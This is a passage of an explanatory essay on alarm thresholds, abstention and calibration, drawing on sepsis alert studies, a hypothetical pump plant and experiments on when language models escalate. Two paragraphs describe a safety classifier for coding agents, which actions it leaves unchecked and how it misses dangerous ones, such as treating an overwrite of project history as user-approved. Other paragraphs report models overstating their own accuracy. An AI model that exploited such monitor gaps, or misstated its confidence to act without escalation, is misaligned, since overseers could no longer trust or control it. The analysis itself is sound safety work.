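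The main problem here was the model's poor accuracy rather than the rarity of sepsis. The false alarm rate was about 17%, so an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by only 1.9. With a detector as good as the one on the pumps, almost 90% of alerts would have been correct at the same base rate. The area under the model's ROC curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, a 2026 review, pooled several such studies and found an area of 0.65.

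Part of the gap came from timing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by picking up signs that staff already suspect sepsis, even if its alarms come too late to prevent anything. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. HealthITAnalytics reported that the model's accuracy was only about 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

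Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, after each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. The threshold was set separately for each system so that the model caught 60% of cases. The predictive value, meaning the share of alarms that were correct, was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model at the same hit rate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local tuning on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine near Boston.

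| Version and place | Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan | 7% | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| Second, Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Second, Oregon | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 26% |
| Second, Emory | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| Second, MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 20% |
| Second, Tufts | 3.3% | 62% | 12% | 14.5% |

Michigan had more than twice the sepsis rate of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, yet a lower predictive value, because its false alarm rate was four times as high. The two Michigan rows also show how little a better hit rate can do. The second version caught nearly twice the share of cases at about the same false alarm rate, but its alarms were hardly more likely to be true. (The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.)

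These figures count each patient once, however many alarms the patient sets off. Tuttle and colleagues also judged the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Counted this way, the predictive value at Tufts was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one instead of 6. Wong, Currey and colleagues found 21 to 35 alerts for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse who responds to each alert experiences, while the per-patient figure suits a decision made once per stay, such as putting someone on a watch list. A hospital comparing products needs to know which figure each seller is quoting.

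Published results for other sepsis alarms vary just as widely. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for alerts in emergency departments. One rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has a reported hit rate of 71% and a predictive value of 16.7% among patients not already on antibiotics. TREWS may still be useful. In a five-hospital study reviewed in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), the death rate among sepsis patients was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. The quick responses were not assigned at random, however, so the patients who received them may have differed in other ways.

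### Raising the predictive value

Only better discrimination reduces both kinds of error. If new sensors raised the pumps' d′ from 3 to 4, the best threshold would be 2.75. The system would catch 8.9 faults a day with 30 false shutdowns, and the daily cost would fall from 216 to 83. But the plant would have to pay for the sensors, and 77% of shutdowns would still be false.

A plant can also raise predictive value by running the system only where faults are more common. Suppose the oldest tenth of the pumps had half of the faults. Watching only those pumps, with the threshold still at 2.50, would raise the predictive value from 10% to 36%. But the system would miss the five faults a day in the other pumps, and the total cost would rise to 333. Watching every pump, with a threshold of 1.96 for the old ones and 2.69 for the rest, would cut the total cost to 189, although the predictive value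 would be only about 11%. Predictive value is a poor target on its own, because a designer can always raise it by ignoring hard cases.

Restricting the system to a higher-risk group may not raise the predictive value if harmless cases in that group look more like real ones. At Tufts, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). But 13.7% of alarms in the older group were correct, against 22.9% in the younger group, because the system flagged 32% of older patients without sepsis and 0.8% of younger ones.

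Anthropic's filter for coding agents lets the agent read files and edit code inside the user's project without calling the classifier, which checks all other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. The skipped actions can do little harm because reading a file changes nothing and the user can review edits through version control. A bad edit can still get through unchecked, but the user can usually reverse it.

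When the base rate changes, the designer should also correct the system's stated probabilities. The likelihood ratio of a given score stays the same as long as faults and harmless cases still produce the same scores as before, so only the starting odds need replacing. If the base rate moves from p₁ to p₂,

new odds = old odds × [p₂/(1 − p₂)] ÷ [p₁/(1 − p₁)].

With ten faults a day, a pump that scores 2.50 has a 2% probability of a fault. With one fault a day, the same score means a probability of about 0.2%. To keep acting only when the probability is at least 2%, the system has to raise its threshold from 2.50 to 3.27. This reduces false shutdowns from 62 a day to about 5 and the daily cost from 78 to 36, which makes the system worth having again.

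This correction takes almost no computation, but at the new threshold the system catches only 40% of faults instead of 69%. The correction also requires a good estimate of the new base rate, which takes time to get when events are rare. It fails if the faults themselves have changed. For example, a new type of pump that breaks down in a different way needs new data on the scores the system gives it.

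Hospitals often try to reduce the burden of alerts by muting repeats for some hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that muting reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. At Tufts, muting lowered the area under the ROC curve in the hourly analysis from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms caused later ones to be muted that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

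### A second check on flagged cases

A slower, more careful check is often impractical to run on every case, but a system can run it on the few that a fast check flags. Suppose a vibration test confirmed 90% of faulty pumps and cleared 95% of healthy ones, and its errors were independent of the first score's. Running it on every pump that scored above 2.50 would leave 6.2 hits and 3.1 false shutdowns a day. The predictive value would rise from 10% to 67%, but the cost would fall only from 216 to 192, because the test would wrongly clear some faulty pumps.

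The larger gain comes from also lowering the first threshold. A threshold of 1.50 costs more than having no system when there is no second check, but with the check it would catch 8.4 faults with 33 false shutdowns, at a cost of 113. The plant would have to run 677 tests a day instead of 69. If each test cost 0.1 unit, the total would be 181 with the lower threshold and 199 with the higher one, so the lower threshold would still be better. Each test would also take some of the ten minutes before a fault does its damage.

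Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, built a sepsis alarm that runs a second check on uncertain scores. Their older model, COMPOSER, used vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data, and sounded an alarm at a score of 0.6. The new system sounds the alarm directly at 0.75 or above. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the doctors' notes for symptoms, which the system uses to weigh sepsis against conditions that resemble it. Because this range starts below the old threshold, the second check can catch cases the old model missed as well as remove false alarms. On 1,746 emergency visits, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the share of sepsis cases detected barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.1%. The system did about as well on 754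 new visits after it was deployed in two emergency departments.

The language model helped because the notes contained evidence that the original model's score lacked. Restricting the original model to patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection raised its predictive value just as much, to 55.4%, without a language model. But that restriction excludes patients whose infections nobody suspects, for whom an early warning would be most useful.

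The new system's predictive value was 52.9%, compared with 14.5% for Epic's model at Tufts, but most of that difference could come from the base rate. Sepsis was five times as common in these emergency visits as at Tufts, at 16.6%. If both studies counted patients in the same way, an alarm multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 5.6 in the new system and by 5.0 at Tufts. At the Tufts base rate, the new system's predictive value would be only about 16%. This doesn't show that the systems are equally good, because the two groups of patients may also have differed in how hard they were to diagnose.

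Both stages of Anthropic's two-stage filter read the same user messages and agent commands, and only the final instruction differs. In results Anthropic published in March 2026, adding the second stage still cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

Raising the first stage's threshold would probably have worked less well than adding the second stage. If the first stage's scores for safe and dangerous actions followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to cut false alarms to 0.4% would have missed about 41% of the dangerous actions. By the same rough estimate, the second stage's reasoning raised d′, the distance between the curves' centers in standard deviations, from 2.9 to 3.6.

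Because the sample held only 52 dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that such cases are scarce because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to catch and label it. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, which supports the direction of the change but is weak evidence of its size in real use. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

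Anthropic doesn't report how common dangerous actions are, so the filter's predictive value is unknown. If 1 in 1,000 of the checked actions were dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's flags and about 17% of the full pipeline's blocks would be correct. At 1 in 10,000, 2% of the pipeline's blocks would be correct. Even that might be acceptable, because a needless block does little harm compared with a dangerous action that the filter misses. Anthropic regards the filter as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but not as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

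## When to abstain: the rule with two thresholds

A second check is worth doing only when a fault is likely enough to worry about but not likely enough to justify a shutdown. A system with such a check available therefore needs two thresholds. It ignores cases below the lower one and acts on cases above the upper one. In between it abstains, meaning that it declines to decide, and usually escalates the case to a person.

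### Chow's rule

The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognize printed characters. A machine that can't distinguish a smudged 3 from an 8 can reject the character and leave it to a clerk. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the best policy for when to reject.

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention c, the machine's expected penalty for answering is its chance of being wrong, so it should abstain whenever that chance exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for two possible answers, which is to abstain when the probability of the event lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, the machine answers "no" below 20%, "yes" above 80%, and abstains in between. If c is above 0.5, it never abstains, because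 the more likely of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

They also show that two ordinary classifiers can carry out the rule, one with its threshold at c and the other at 1 − c. The system uses their answer when they agree and abstains when they disagree. It therefore doesn't need exact probabilities everywhere. At c = 0.2, for example, it treats probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way because both are above 0.8.

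This version treats both kinds of error as equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general version for any losses, which compares the loss from abstaining with the expected loss of the best decision available. For a pump with fault probability q, the expected loss is 50q if it is left running and 1 − q if it is shut down. An operator's check has a loss of 0.1. Calling the operator gives the lowest expected loss when q is between 0.002 and 0.9, because both of the other losses then exceed 0.1.

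### Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds

Medicine has the same rule in a different form. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing.

Chow gave abstention a fixed price, but a medical test can also be wrong. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give formulas that allow for this. If the test costs k and has hit rate H and false alarm rate F, then in the notation used for the pumps

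lower threshold = (F × C_FA + k) / (F × C_FA + H × C_miss)

upper threshold = [(1 − F) × C_FA − k] / [(1 − F) × C_FA + (1 − H) × C_miss].

For a perfect test, H = 1 and F = 0, so the formulas reduce to k/C_miss and 1 − k/C_FA. For the pumps, the thresholds are 0.1/50 = 0.002 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the same as under Chow's rule.

De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain the two thresholds by whether a test result could change the decision to treat. Without a test, the doctor treats if the probability of disease is above a single threshold. If a free but imperfect test is available, the lower threshold is the probability at which a positive result would only just raise the patient to that single threshold, and the upper threshold is the probability at which a negative result would only just lower the patient to it. Outside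 this range no result would change the decision, so even a free test is useless.

The range for testing depends heavily on how ill the patient is. In one reviewed study, clinicians in South Africa decided how to manage hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied a treatment threshold of about 80% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. With a rapid molecular test available, the calculated range for testing was 8.2% to 97% for the stable patient and 0.08% to 23% for the unstable one. When delay can kill, doctors should treat immediately at many probabilities where they would test a stable patient first.

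### The pumps with an operator

The probabilities 0.002 and 0.9 correspond to pump scores of 1.73 and 4.53. The table compares the resulting rule with the best single threshold and with three variations. One raises the price of a call, another limits the number of calls, and the third replaces the operator with the vibration test described earlier. The table assumes that every operator is always right and responds promptly.

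| Second check | Check from probability | Shut down from probability | Checks per day | Missed faults | False shutdowns | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.02 | 0 | 3.1 | 62 | 216 |
| Operator, 0.1 per call | 0.002 | 0.9 | 425 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 94 |
| Operator, 0.5 per call | 0.01 | 0.5 | 121 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 177 |
| Operator, 0.1 per call, at most 100 calls | 0.012 | 0.39 | 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 139 |
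| Vibration test, 0.1 per test | 0.003 | 0.14 | 284 | 1.8 | 21 | 139 |

The operator cuts the daily cost from 216 to 94. Missed faults fall by two thirds and false shutdowns almost disappear. But the operator receives about 425 calls a day, one every three and a half minutes around the clock, and 98% of them concern healthy pumps. The whole gain depends on a person answering every call correctly within ten minutes. That is a strong assumption, and later sections test it against experiments and workplace records.

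If the operator never makes mistakes, the upper threshold hardly matters. Sending the most suspicious pumps to the operator instead of shutting them down automatically would add only about 0.04 units a day. The upper threshold becomes valuable when the check can fail. The vibration test wrongly clears one faulty pump in ten, so it does more harm than good when the probability of a fault is above 14%. Skipping the test for those pumps saves about 16 units a day.

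A limit on calls also lowers the upper threshold. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) covers systems whose designers can't assign a cost to abstention but know how many cases someone can process. It credits Chow with solving that version in 1957. If the plant's operator can take only 100 calls a day, the best rule is the same as if each call cost 0.61 units. The system then has to shut down pumps that are only 39% likely to be faulty, because the operator's time is better spent on other pumps.

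All these thresholds rely on the system's probabilities being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for each class of case. As with a single threshold, a designer can instead choose the pair of thresholds with the lowest total cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes this method in terms of two points on the ROC curve. The method gives the same answer as Chow's rule when the probabilities are exact, and has done better than Chow's rule on real data.

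### Coverage and the error on accepted cases

Machine learning researchers study this problem under the name selective prediction. They evaluate a system that can abstain by its coverage, the share of cases it decides itself, and its selective risk, the average loss on those cases. Moving either threshold changes both measures, so a designer can plot selective risk against coverage.

A designer can set a loss for each abstention, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by the expected loss of the best decision, accepts those below a cutoff and abstains on the rest. For the pumps, a limit of 100 calls a day is a minimum coverage of 99%. An organization can therefore set whichever of the three numbers it knows best.

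With a perfect operator on call, the pump system decides about 96% of cases itself and gets 0.01% of them wrong. But when events are rare, a low error rate is as uninformative as high accuracy, so the selective risk has to weight each error by the harm it causes.

Two systems with nearly the same overall accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule chosen in advance determined which verdicts went to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

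Both shares look high for a gain of three or four percentage points, since a perfect reviewer would achieve that gain on average by checking a random 12% or 13% of cases. The researchers required the result to hold up statistically on cases they had set aside, which presumably accounts for some of the extra review. But the comparison still shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide to staffing, because the amount of review needed depends on whether the system escalates its wrong answers. Averages can also hide failures within an agent's work, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling all the steps can conceal overconfidence at the later ones.

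### Unfamiliar cases and conformal prediction

The two-threshold rule catches cases that look partly like a fault and partly like normal running, but not cases unlike any the system has seen. A pump whose sensor has died and reports a steady zero might get a very low score, so the system would ignore the pump with high confidence. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstaining on the first kind of case "ambiguity rejection" and abstaining on the second "novelty rejection".

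Conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s, can do both. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The designer first chooses an error rate, say 5%, and a measure of how unusual a case is. For each new pump, the system provisionally labels the pump healthy and calculates what share of all cases, including the new one, are at least as unusual as the new one. It then does the same with the label "faulty". It keeps every label whose share is above 5%.

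The result is a set that contains one label, both or neither. If it contains one, the system accepts that label. The system abstains if the set contains both, because the evidence is ambiguous, or neither, because the pump doesn't resemble past cases of either kind.

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set will contain the true label at least 95% of the time. This holds however the scores are distributed and even for a poor model, although a poor model will abstain more. The guarantee requires past and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Worn bearings or a new supplier would break that condition, so the guarantee can fail when unfamiliar cases start to appear.

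The 5% also isn't the error rate on the cases the system accepts. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so

error rate on accepted cases = (overall error rate − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

If 60% of sets contain one label, 40% contain both and none are empty, every error falls on the accepted cases, so their error rate is 5/60, or 8.3%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used conflicting formulas for this rate. Some had also overlooked an adjustment needed when designers calibrate a system only once. The adjustment matters most when they have few calibration cases.

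A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only the average error rate. Faults make up 0.1% of pump checks, so a system that always ruled out a fault would meet a 5% error limit. The average can also hide a high error rate in any subgroup. For example, an error rate of 1% on nine tenths of the pumps and 41% on the oldest tenth averages 5%.

A designer can protect a group by calibrating on it separately, but only if someone has thought to define that group. For example, if the system compares possible faults only with past faults, the 5% limit applies to faults specifically. The system then needs at least 19 past faults before it can rule out a fault at all, and many more for a useful result.

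### COMPOSER

The sepsis model COMPOSER, whose later version uses a language model for uncertain scores, first became known for abstaining. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was developed and tested on 515,720 patients from emergency departments and intensive care units in two US hospital systems. The model runs every hour in three steps. First, it gives less weight to old measurements. Second, it compares the patient with two reference sets, one of hours from patients with sepsis and one of hours from patients without it. If the patient is too unusual for both sets at the 5% level, COMPOSER labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. Otherwise, it calculates the score in the third step.

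The developers chose reference cases partly because they had few missing measurements and accurate predictions. New patients are therefore not exchangeable with the reference sets, so the formal guarantee of conformal prediction doesn't apply. The test works as a filter, and the developers had to establish its value by experiment.

Across more than six million predictions, COMPOSER labeled about 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% of hours with it as indeterminate. It typically rejected every relevant hour for only about 1% of patients with sepsis. At the hospital system that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER gave 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network. The plain network also lacked the first step, so the reduction can't all be attributed to abstention. The reported predictive value in intensive care hardly differed, at 24.3% against 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile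 with such a large drop in false alarms.

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. Neither sets off an alarm, so abstaining could have the same effect as an all-clear. They suggest sorting indeterminate cases by cause, so that missing data could prompt a request for more laboratory tests.

Some of the false alarms in the later version by Shashikumar and colleagues were still useful. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time.

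*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of sending COMPOSER's alerts to nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before the alerts began with 1,152 in the 145 days after. The death rate was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. Based on a statistical model that adjusted for season, severity and other factors, the estimated death rate in the later period would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. That is an estimated reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives saved.

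More than half of that benefit comes from an increase that the model predicted but never happened. The study did not randomize patients and had no control group from the same period, and deaths fell significantly in only one of the two departments. The researchers also did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

The death rate could also have fallen partly because more patients counted as septic. A patient counted only if doctors had ordered a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, and alerts may lead doctors to order both for milder cases. The number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while deaths among them stayed at about 0.75 a day. But the second period was mostly winter, which could explain the increase, and average severity at onset did not change. Even if the benefit is real, the study can't show that abstention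 contributed to it, because it compared the whole alert system with no COMPOSER alerts.

### What happens when the system abstains

Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to abstaining. In a fast system, that loss depends on what happens until someone decides and what happens if nobody does. The designer has to choose a default action, and each choice can do harm.

Suppose nobody answered any of the 425 daily calls about the pumps. If every pump kept running, the daily cost would be 469, nearly as bad as the 500 for having no system. If every pump stopped, it would be 468. The two are almost equal because about one call in 50 concerns a real fault, and a missed fault costs 50 times as much as a false shutdown. A better default is to return to the single threshold, stopping pumps with a fault probability above 2% and leaving the others on. That reduces the cost to 216, the same as if there had never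 been an operator. The default can therefore differ from case to case, using information the system already has.

A reversible hold can do better still. If the plant could run a doubtful pump at low speed at a cost of 0.2 units, and this prevented damage until someone looked at it, the cost would be 136 if nobody answered promptly. Software often allows similar holds. Instead of deleting a database immediately, an agent can wait for approval or move the data to where the user can restore it. This does little harm if nothing else depends on the deletion. But a pause only works as a hold if the situation doesn't change in the meantime, and it did change during the pause built into Uber's test car.

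People often think doing nothing is the safe choice. De Rooij and colleagues report that many doctors would not treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, though the threshold calculated from the harms of treating and not treating is about 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about causing a death by treating than about allowing one by not treating. A designer who shares that feeling will choose "continue" as the default too often.

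In other settings, designers assume that stopping or pulling over is safe. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked hard but struck her, then stopped. According to the recall notice Cruise filed with US regulators the following month, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

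Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a lane blocks traffic and other drivers may hit it. But pulling over requires the car to move, which is safe only if nobody is in the way. Cruise's software started to pull over without detecting that the pedestrian was under the car. Cruise then changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a collision like this one.

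## Whether the system's confidence can be trusted

The pump plant's one-threshold and two-threshold rules both depend on the system's probabilities being right. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated system gives each of 100 pumps a 2% chance of a fault, about two of them should have one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates calibration with weather forecasts, following the statistician A. P. Dawid. A forecaster whose average forecast matches the overall share of rainy days passes only a minimal test. Dawid's stricter test requires rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on.

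### Testing calibration

Suppose the plant also has a language model that reads each repair report and works out which part to replace. It can order the part itself or send the report to an engineer. A wrong order costs four times as much as the engineer's time, so the model should order a part only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. To test the model's confidence, the staff take 1,000 old reports whose right part is known and group them by the model's stated confidence.

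| Stated confidence | Reports | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 65% | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 75% | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The model is ten percentage points overconfident in every group. Its answers at a stated confidence of 75% are right only 65% of the time, so a 75% threshold lets it act on answers with a 65% chance of being right. If an engineer's check costs 1 and a wrong order costs 4, acting on a report in that group costs an average of 0.35 × 4, or 1.4. Based on the stated confidence, the plant would expect the 1,000 reports to cost 760, but they would cost 1,040, which is more than the 1,000 for sending every report to the engineer. Raising the threshold to a stated 85% would cut the cost to 920.

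DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in general that if a system overstates its probabilities by μ, its effective threshold falls by μ and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. The expected cost also rises with the size of the bias when a system is underconfident and escalates cases it could have handled.

The test needs enough cases in each group. With 300 reports, an observed 65% has a margin of error of about five points, so a ten-point gap is clear. Rare events need far more cases. Measuring a frequency of 2% to within half a point takes about 3,000, and only about 87 of the 10,000 daily pump checks get a probability between 1% and 4%, so the plant would need about five weeks to collect 3,000 of them.

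### Why errors near the threshold matter most

Researchers often summarize such a table by its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is ten points. But many gaps have no effect on what the system does. If the threshold is 75%, a system can state 96% confidence in answers that are right 88% of the time without harm, because it should act either way. But if it states 80% for answers that are right 70% of the time, it will act when it should escalate.

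*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one. Miscalibration does harm only when the stated and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold for handing off, and the harm grows with the distance from the true probability to that threshold. Small calibration errors therefore matter only near the threshold. A very confident answer that is probably wrong does more harm, and no adjustment to the threshold will reliably catch it.

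Shaikh simulated this by making some of the tasks the small model would fail look like ones it would complete. When 30% of those tasks looked completable, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks the small model escalated also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a manager watching only the escalation rate might have thought the system was improving.

A useless system can still have a low average error. If the pump system gave every pump a 0.1% chance of a fault, it would be perfectly calibrated, because that is the base rate, but it would never shut a pump down. The Brier score is a better summary because it also measures how well a system tells cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. But fewer than 1% of pump checks have a probability near 2%, so they barely affect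 either average, and the plant has to examine them separately.

### Recalibration and its limits

Designers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the system. They take cases that the system did not see in training and fit a formula that converts its scores or stated probabilities into observed frequencies. Platt scaling uses

log-odds of the event = a × score + b,

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the pumps, the fit would give a = 3 and b = −11.4, so a score of 2.50 would mean a probability of 2%. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number. Dividing by 2 turns a stated 95% into 81% and a stated 75% into 63%, but leaves 50% where it is. A more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits a rising staircase and usually needs more data.

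These methods normally keep cases in the same order, so they can't help if a system is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six language models on judging a writer's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to being correct or higher for wrong answers. In three models it was clearly higher for wrong answers, so sending their least confident answers to a person would have selected the answers more likely to be right. This was a case study of one unusual task, but a company that escalates by confidence should check for the same problem in its own work.

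Recalibration also fails after the inputs change, because the formula describes the old relation between scores and events. Suppose worn bearings raised the scores of all healthy pumps by 0.5. The system would still give a pump that scored 2.50 a 2% chance of a fault, but the true chance would be about 0.65%. False shutdowns would rise from 62 to 227 a day, and the daily cost from 216 to 382. Fitting the formula again on new cases would reduce the cost to 311. It could not restore the original 216, because the scores of healthy and faulty pumps would now overlap more. (If only the base rate had changed, correcting the odds would be enough.)

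Language models have the same weakness. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that models that can assess their own answers do so less well on unfamiliar inputs. It argues that a model's stated confidence is more generated text, based on how people express confidence rather than on how often the model is right.

### "Act or Escalate?"

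The experiment in which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds of eight language models also tested whether the models escalate when they should. By Chow's rule, that is when the probability of being right is below

1 − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error),

which is where the 75% for the repair reports comes from. The cases came from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth set, of moral dilemmas for driverless cars, served as a side check.

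In the main runs, the accuracy figure in the prompt came from a simple rule, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Every model escalated less as this figure rose, but the threshold at which models switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting ranged from about 53% to above 100%. Two models had thresholds above 100%, which means that, judging by their overall pattern, they would escalate more than half of their cases even if the rule were never wrong. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

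The researchers then removed the accuracy figure from the prompt to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often as it had when the prompt gave an accuracy of 90%, they counted 90% as its estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and case type. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The individual estimates are rough because the method assumes that a model's own uncertainty affects its decisions in the same way as an accuracy figure in the prompt.

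GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some toxic comments. Confidence was also a poor predictor of caution: Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, yet it was one of the two models with thresholds above 100%. A company has to measure both the threshold and the calibration of any model it plans to use.

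The researchers also tried to correct two of the models' choices by telling them that an error was four times as bad as escalating, letting them reason longer, or both. The table shows the share of choices that matched the best rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
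| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved when given only the costs, possibly because its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

Reasoning takes time, however. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model, released in November 2026, takes about 232 seconds to begin its answer at its highest effort setting. That is almost four of the ten minutes before a pump fault does its damage, and far too long for a car. Lower settings are faster, so a designer has to test whether the choices are still good at a setting that is fast enough for the system.

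Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, worked best. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. It then made the best choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including cases about films, which were not in the training examples.

Without the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At very high or low cost ratios, that guess was good enough. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the exact accuracy matters, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

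The training taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. Whoever uses the model would have to measure that probability by labeling enough past cases of each kind, and measure it again when the work changes. The fine-tuned model solves the easier half of the problem, comparing the probability with the threshold, which a line of ordinary software can also do.

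### Rewards for guessing

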